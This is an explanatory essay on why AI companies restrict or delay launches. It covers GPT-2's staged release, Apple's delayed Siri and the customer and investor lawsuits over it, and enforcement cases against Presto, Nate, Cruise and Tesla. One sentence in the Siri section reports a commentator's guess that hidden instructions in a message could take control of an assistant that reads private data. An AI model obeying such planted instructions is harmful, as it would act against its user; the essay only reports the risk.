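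On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it, often for a page or more. It published a paper and a small version of the model but kept the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. Dario Amodei co-wrote the post, and his company, Anthropic, held back Mythos Preview seven years later.

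| 2019 | Largest version that anyone could download | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Gave its safety reason and promised a review |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with selected partners and listed what it considered in deciding on releases |
| August | 774 million | Published the promised review |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published its findings on misuse |

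OpenAI expected others to copy GPT-2. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Some developers of similar models, including the Allen Institute, also held back their largest versions. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes a student in Munich who rebuilt GPT-2 and kept it private, and students at Brown University who published their version. The restriction therefore delayed capable outsiders by months at most.

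OpenAI and its partners meanwhile studied the risk. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains that the small increase between the last two made the company more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

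OpenAI's reason for the restriction also changed. By November, other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a full staged release. The restriction was therefore partly a demonstration in its last months, which someone judging it only by the reason OpenAI gave in February would have missed.

### Was the caution sound, mistaken or publicity?

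Many researchers were suspicious from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among academics who study language. Some thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI may have withheld it only to attract media attention. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) explained the reasoning behind this charge, that journalists write more about research if it sounds dangerous, but also accepted that there were legitimate arguments for caution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no side on the decision itself but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that developers must consider how people will misuse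 their models.

A shortage of chips doesn't explain why OpenAI restricted GPT-2, because people would have run the model on their own computers. The company also wasn't hiding a weak model, since it gave the full version to outside researchers, and other groups built equivalents.

Safety and publicity are harder to separate. OpenAI's conduct after February fits a sincere concern fairly well, since it published its review on time, considered its partners' findings and released the model when the case for withholding it weakened. A company that only wanted headlines would have had little need for months of research on detecting fake text. But the staged release also produced four announcements instead of one, and a company can benefit from the attention without having planned it.

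The lack of known misuse doesn't show whether the concern was correct. The model might have been harmless, the delay might have worked, or misuse might have gone unnoticed. The months before November can't settle this because the full model wasn't yet public. The small difference in credibility between the two largest versions is better evidence. It suggests that by the end, withholding only the largest one protected people very little.

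Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report led by Stanford University, interpreted the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias and prepare for misuse. OpenAI had chosen its own partners, but the report recommended that a neutral board choose who gets early access in future, so that testers needn't fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

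OpenAI was probably sincere and probably overestimated the danger of this model. It could have avoided some of the suspicion by publishing evidence of the danger in February. A company that restricts access today could also honestly believe its stated reason and be wrong.

### Signs that were visible at the time

In hindsight, four signs seem to distinguish the weaker products: people doing part of the work, a cap on users that hardly changes, no clear condition for expanding access, and repeated delays. GPT-2 showed only some of these signs.

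| Sign | M | Duplex | Behemoth | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People did part of the work | Yes, and Facebook said so vaguely at launch | Yes, and Google mentioned it in a technical post | No | No |
| The user cap hardly moved | Yes, for more than two years | No, it went from four cities to 43 states in four months | Nobody outside had general access | No, a larger version came out about every three months |
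| No clear condition for expanding | Marcus wanted "a good place from an automation standpoint" | "A good experience" | None that Meta announced | A list of considerations, but no thresholds |
| Repeated delays | No public date to miss | No obvious ones | Yes, but outsiders learned of them from leaks | No |

None of the three companies published a firm threshold for expanding access, so vague conditions don't help tell these cases apart. OpenAI came closest by listing considerations such as how soon others would copy the model and how strong the demand was for beneficial uses. Human help is a useful sign when judging a service, but a company can't have staff assist a model that people download, so the absence of human help with GPT-2 isn't evidence that the model was strong.

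Repeated delays are often hard for outsiders to see. Meta set its dates for Behemoth internally, and the public learned about three of them at once. Even when outsiders see a delay, either a weak model or inadequate safeguards could be the cause, because improving safeguards can also take longer than planned.

How a restriction changes over time is more useful. M stayed small for over two years and Behemoth's launch kept being delayed, while Duplex and GPT-2 reached more people at each step. But Duplex expanded to 43 states while people were still doing part of the work in a third of its calls. Expansion therefore shows that the company can afford to serve more users, but it doesn't show that the software works without human help.

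Releasing smaller models while withholding the largest doesn't by itself show why a company is restricting access. OpenAI and Meta both did this, OpenAI because it thought its largest model was too powerful and Meta, reportedly, because its largest wasn't powerful enough. The two cases differed in outside access. OpenAI's partners could test the full GPT-2 from May 2019, whereas outsiders had only Meta's description of Behemoth.

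### Why exposed cases are not a fair sample

Reporters investigate when they suspect a gap between a company's claims and its product, and they rarely write about a restriction that turns out to have an honest reason. M, Duplex and Behemoth are therefore poor evidence of how often restricted launches hide a weak product.

Suppose 100 companies restrict a launch, and 25 of them are covering up a weak product while 75 have given an honest reason. Reporters expose 10 of the 25 and write detailed accounts of only 3 of the 75. A reader who knows only these 13 stories would find a hidden weakness in 77% of them, although the true share is 25%. Readers can also make the opposite mistake, because they may assume that the 15 companies nobody exposed were honest.

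The same problem affects the warning signs. Human help looks like strong evidence of a technical limit that would last in the case of M, but Waymo also began with safety drivers, and Utah's acne prescriptions began with a physician approving each one. To find out how often human help predicts failure, someone would have to list restricted launches as they happen, record their warning signs and check every product a few years later, including those that became ordinary without drawing attention. Official cases would be no fairer a sample, since regulators' findings of hidden human labour and customers' lawsuits over Apple's late Siri features also start from complaints.

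Judgments of a restricted launch also depend on when they are made. In May 2019, Duplex was a supposedly automated service that relied on a call centre. During the pandemic, by Google's count, it needed people for 1 call in 100.

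## Court and enforcement records

A company risks little by giving reporters a misleading reason for a restriction. It risks more when people rely on its statement to buy shares or products, because courts and regulators can then examine that statement. Unlike reporters, they can also demand internal documents and question executives under oath.

### Silence and half-truths

The main American rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets. Part (b) forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if doing so makes the speaker's other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors who sue must also show that the speaker meant to deceive them or was reckless,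 that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss.

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), decided whether the rule also covers silence. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil containing close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020, and Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. Its shares fell 41% in 2018 when it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had committed fraud by breaking a separate SEC rule, Item 303. That rule requires companies to report known trends that are likely to affect their business.

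The Court unanimously disagreed. Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because it leaves out a fact needed to understand it correctly, but not over a pure omission, where the company said nothing and the circumstances gave its silence no special meaning. A company that breaks a duty to disclose something therefore commits this kind of fraud only if the omission makes something it did say misleading.

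Companies that stay silent still face some legal risk. The SEC can enforce Item 303, and investors can sue under a different law if a registration statement, the document a company files before offering securities to the public, omits a required fact. That matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public in 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, including omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important to a purchase. Only the government can enforce the Act, so customers usually sue under state laws, many of which don't require proof that the company meant to deceive.

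The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also forbids misleading omissions. A seller may not hide information that an average consumer needs to decide on a purchase, or present it ambiguously. The directive therefore covers some silence that Rule 10b-5(b) doesn't, but it protects consumers, not investors.

### "To focus on quality"

Suppose a listed company's telephone assistant has failed 60% of the company's own test calls, and the chief executive has seen the results. The company then announces, "We are launching in selected markets to focus on quality."

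The sentence may be literally true, since a small launch could give engineers time to repair the assistant. But investors could take it to mean that the assistant already works and the company wants to maintain a high standard. They would argue that omitting the failure rate made it a half-truth. The company would reply that "quality" is too vague to mislead anyone, a defence known as puffery. It would also argue that a company with a finished product would have little need to focus on quality.

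The investors would probably lose if they relied on this sentence alone. Their case would be much stronger if the chief executive had also called the assistant reliable, because the test results would help prove that the executive knew this was false. The company could still argue that the failures weren't material if the assistant was expected to bring in only 1% of the company's revenue.

A customer's position depends on what they bought. For example, a Dane who bought a phone because advertisements promised the assistant has a plausible complaint if the assistant never arrives in Denmark, but someone who bought nothing has no loss to claim.

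| What the company announces | Investors' fraud claim | Customers' deception claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None under Rule 10b-5(b) | Weak, unless it sold the assistant without mentioning a serious fault |
| "We are launching in selected markets to focus on quality" | Possible, but weak | Weak, unless its advertising promised more |
| "The assistant works reliably, and we are starting in selected markets" | Fairly strong if executives knew the test results | Fairly strong for people who bought it |
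| "The assistant completes 95% of calls" | Strong if executives knew the true rate | Strong for people who bought it |
| "The assistant fails 60% of test calls, so we are holding it back" | None | None |

The legal risk is another reason to trust a precise claim over a vague one. But it also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague explanations, or no explanation at all, which is often even safer.

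### Apple's personalised Siri

Apple promised a more capable Siri at its developer conference in June 2024. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* describes a demonstration in which Siri combined information from several apps to answer "when does my mom's flight land?" That September, Apple released an iPhone 16 ad in which the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of someone met at a restaurant a month earlier. The phones went on sale without these abilities.

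On 7 March 2025 Apple announced a delay to its more personalized Siri features. Its only explanation in the statement was that the work would take "longer than we thought", and it expected to release the features "in the coming year". Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) reproduces the statement.

Outsiders had to guess the cause. Willison (2025), commenting on the announcement, suspected a security problem. The new Siri would read private data and act on the user's behalf, so a stranger might be able to take control of it by sending a message with hidden instructions. That was a sensible guess, but a leak a week later supported a different explanation.

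Robby Walker, the executive in charge of Siri, told staff that Apple had delayed the features because of their quality, according to a Bloomberg report carried as The Edge Malaysia's *Apple's Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025). They worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. If each request succeeds or fails independently, the chance of getting through five requests without a mistake is

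$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5\approx 13\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.8^5\approx 33\%$$

Walker also said that other Apple projects might now be more urgent, so part of the remaining delay could have been due to Apple's priorities. He thought competitors might have launched their products "in this state or worse". The capability shortfall was real, but the length of the delay also depended on the standard Apple chose.

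The condition of the 2024 prototype is harder to establish. Bloomberg reported that Apple had a "barely working prototype" when it showed the features on video. BGR's *Report Reveals Behind-The-Scenes Drama Over Fake Siri Demo At WWDC 2024* quotes a former employee's account, first published by The Information, that members of the Siri team had never seen working versions of the features demonstrated. The Information's *How Apple Fumbled Siri's AI Makeover* adds that Siri's leaders changed their technical plans several times. For example, they considered pairing a small model on the phone with a large one in the cloud, then decided to build a single large model.

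Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, denied in June 2025 that the demonstration was fake. "We were filming real working software," he told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple categorically denies Siri vaporware claims, and offers a better explanation*. He said the software became unreliable when users went "off the beaten path".

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A prototype that answered a scripted question correctly one time in five would have an 89% chance of producing at least one good take in ten. The film could therefore show real software that was far from ready for customers. As 9to5Mac pointed out, only Apple knows how many takes the film needed.

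Federighi gave a fuller explanation in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025). He said Apple had a first version working before the 2024 conference and had "high confidence" that it could release the features by December, or by spring at the latest. After months of improvements, Apple concluded that the design could never be good enough and moved to a second one. Customers were already suing Apple by then, so Federighi had good reason to stress the company's earlier confidence. His admission that the first version fell short is more credible because it was embarrassing and matched what Walker had told staff privately.

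### The customers' lawsuit and the investors' lawsuit

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple on 19 March 2025, less than two weeks after the company announced the delay. The complaint's central claim was that Apple's advertising led people to expect the features "upon the iPhone's release" (Axios, *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence*). The court combined the case with seven similar ones. Apple argued that its marketing wasn't misleading because it had already delivered nearly two dozen other AI features and had made clear that the features would arrive over time (Berg, 2026, *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*).

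The two sides settled before the judge ruled on that argument. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), signed on 5 May, Apple will pay $250 million, including lawyers' fees. The settlement covers US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Each valid claim pays $25 per phone, which can rise to $95 if few people claim or fall if very many do. Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to claim, and the final approval hearing is set for 24 February 2027 (Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*).

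Apple admits no wrongdoing in the settlement agreement, which forbids both sides from suggesting that anything about Apple's conduct has been proved. The *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) also makes no finding on the merits.

Some readers will take $250 million as a confession anyway. But experts for the customers estimated that buyers had overpaid by $61.06 per phone, and the settlement covers roughly 37 million phones. If Apple had lost at trial and the court had accepted that estimate, it might have owed

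$$37{,}000{,}000\times \$61.06\approx \$2.26\text{ billion}$$

The settlement is about 11% of that amount. Even ignoring legal costs, a company that saw more than an 11% chance of such a loss would save money on average by settling. Apple could therefore have settled even if it expected to win.

The investors' lawsuit, *National Pension Service v. Apple*, is led by South Korea's public pension fund and is separate from the customers' lawsuit, which Apple settled. Several reports confused the two. AppleInsider (2026) began its article on the settlement by telling shareholders they could "rest easy", though it later described the investors' case correctly. The abstract of an article by Nellis (2026) calls the settled case a shareholder lawsuit. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* pointed out the mistake.

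| | Customers' lawsuit | Investors' lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is suing | US iPhone buyers | People who held Apple shares and lost money between May 2024 and May 2025 |
| What they object to | Advertising for the new Siri | Statements about Siri, and about Apple's compliance with a court order on its App Store |
| Main legal basis | State consumer laws | Federal securities-fraud law |
| Central question | Did the advertising mislead buyers? | Did Apple knowingly or recklessly mislead investors? |
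| Status in December 2026 | Settled for $250 million, awaiting final approval | Undecided |

The investors filed a 215-page complaint in January 2026 against Apple and several current and former executives, including Federighi and Tim Cook, according to *Apple, Inc.*, a page by Kessler Topaz, the law firm representing the investors. They allege that Apple barely had a working prototype and demonstrated technology that didn't exist. Apple asked the judge in February to dismiss the case, arguing that nothing proves its executives knew in June 2024 that the features would be so late. It called the fraud claim a "massive and unsupported leap", according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026). Both sides have finished their written arguments, and the judge does not appear to have ruled.

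The ruling could matter more to outsiders than the $250 million did, because if the case continues, the investors' lawyers can demand internal test results and messages, some of which may become public. A dismissal would mean only that the complaint was legally inadequate, not that the prototype worked. A broken promise alone wouldn't prove fraud either, because an executive can honestly believe a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

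### Presto and Nate

Facebook M and Google Duplex relied on people more than many users realised. US authorities have taken action against two smaller companies for misleading investors about similar human help.

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC issued an order finding that Presto had made misleading statements about it between 2021 and 2023. At first, all the units ran on another company's speech recognition, which Presto didn't disclose. Presto later introduced its own technology and claimed that it eliminated human order-taking, but the SEC found that workers in countries such as the Philippines and India handled the vast majority of orders placed through it.

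The original version of Presto's technology needed a person for every order. According to Cooley PubCo's (2025) summary of the findings, a more advanced version still needed people to enter about 70% of orders in the second half of 2023. Presto had advertised a "non-intervention" rate of 95%, but that rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by workers abroad.

Investigators also obtained messages among Presto's executives. In one, quoted by Gunderson Dettmer (2025), an executive wrote that the company would switch to its own technology only "when we've nailed the HITL", meaning the humans in the loop. An outsider counting errors at a drive-through might not have learned that the company's plan depended on these workers.

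Presto settled without paying a fine (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*). It had already left the Nasdaq and sold its assets. The new owners kept the product and renamed the business Presto Phoenix (Mira, 2025, *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*).

Nate, a private company, made an app that was supposed to use AI to buy things from any online shop. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud, and the SEC sued him. Prosecutors alleged that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. These figures are prosecutors' claims in an indictment, so they deserve less weight than findings made after a trial.

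The case also shows that securities-fraud law applies to private companies. Nate's shares weren't publicly traded, but it sold them to investors, who were entitled to truthful statements about what they were buying.

### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, got into trouble for giving an incomplete account of a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise told reporters about the collision but left out the dragging. Its staff tried to show regulators the full video but didn't point out the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that poor internet connections had probably kept some regulators from seeing the video properly.

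California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service in other states as well, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a crash. The restriction in California began with a government order, while elsewhere Cruise had both a damaged reputation and a safety shortfall to deal with, though it at first mentioned only the reputation.

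In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety regulator for leaving the dragging of a pedestrian out of its crash reports. It also paid $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence the investigation. Both penalties were for Cruise's filings with the government, not its statements to reporters. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

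In July 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of deceiving customers by calling its driver-assistance features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because a person had to supervise the car at all times. Tesla argued that its warnings made this clear. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative judge sided with the DMV and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the finding of deception but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend Tesla's sales licence.

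Unlike the cases that settled, the Tesla case ended in a decision after both sides had presented evidence. The dispute was over what Tesla's advertising led people to believe, and Tesla itself told owners to keep watching the road, so the decision provides little evidence of how well the cars drive.

### How much the records reveal

Court records can reveal a commercial motive, which is usually the hardest cause to see from outside. The App Store part of the investors' lawsuit is an example from outside AI. In a separate case, a court had ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to payment pages outside the App Store. Apple allowed this but charged developers 27% on some of those sales, close to its usual 30%. According to the investors' complaint, Apple executives revealed in testimony in February 2025 that the company had designed its response to limit the loss of revenue. The judge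 in that separate case found that Apple had wilfully violated the order, though an appeals court later reversed some of her sanctions.

An AI company's internal forecasts could be just as informative. If the company says it left a country out for safety, but a spreadsheet shows it calculated only the cost of local staff and expected sales, the spreadsheet would be stronger evidence of its motive than any outside test of the product.

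Outsiders rarely get such evidence in time to use it. The SEC's order came more than three years after Presto's first misleading statements. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* had already reported the 70% figure in 2023, from Presto's own filings. The Information had described Nate's reliance on manual work in 2022, almost three years before the charges. Cruise, however, lost its California permits within 22 days of the crash, because the DMV could suspend them without a trial.

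When a case settles, the most useful evidence often stays private. Apple began giving documents to the customers' lawyers in December 2025, but the best public evidence about the new Siri still comes from a leaked meeting and interviews with executives. According to the settlement agreement, the documents confirmed the features' "existence, development, and marketing". This is some evidence that Apple was building the features, but it doesn't show how well they worked in June 2024.

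Many misleading explanations for restrictions never lead to a case. These laws pose little risk to a private company that misleads the public but not its investors or customers, or to a company that quietly leaves a country out and never promises to launch there. The lack of a lawsuit is therefore very weak evidence that a company's explanation is true.

The threat of lawsuits can also leave outsiders with less to check. In June 2025 Federighi said that Apple wouldn't announce a new date for Siri until people could try it, and 9to5Mac noticed that almost everything the company showed at that year's conference was already available for testing. If Apple keeps to this policy, customers are less likely to buy a phone for a feature that doesn't exist, but people outside the company may never know if another feature falls years behind schedule.
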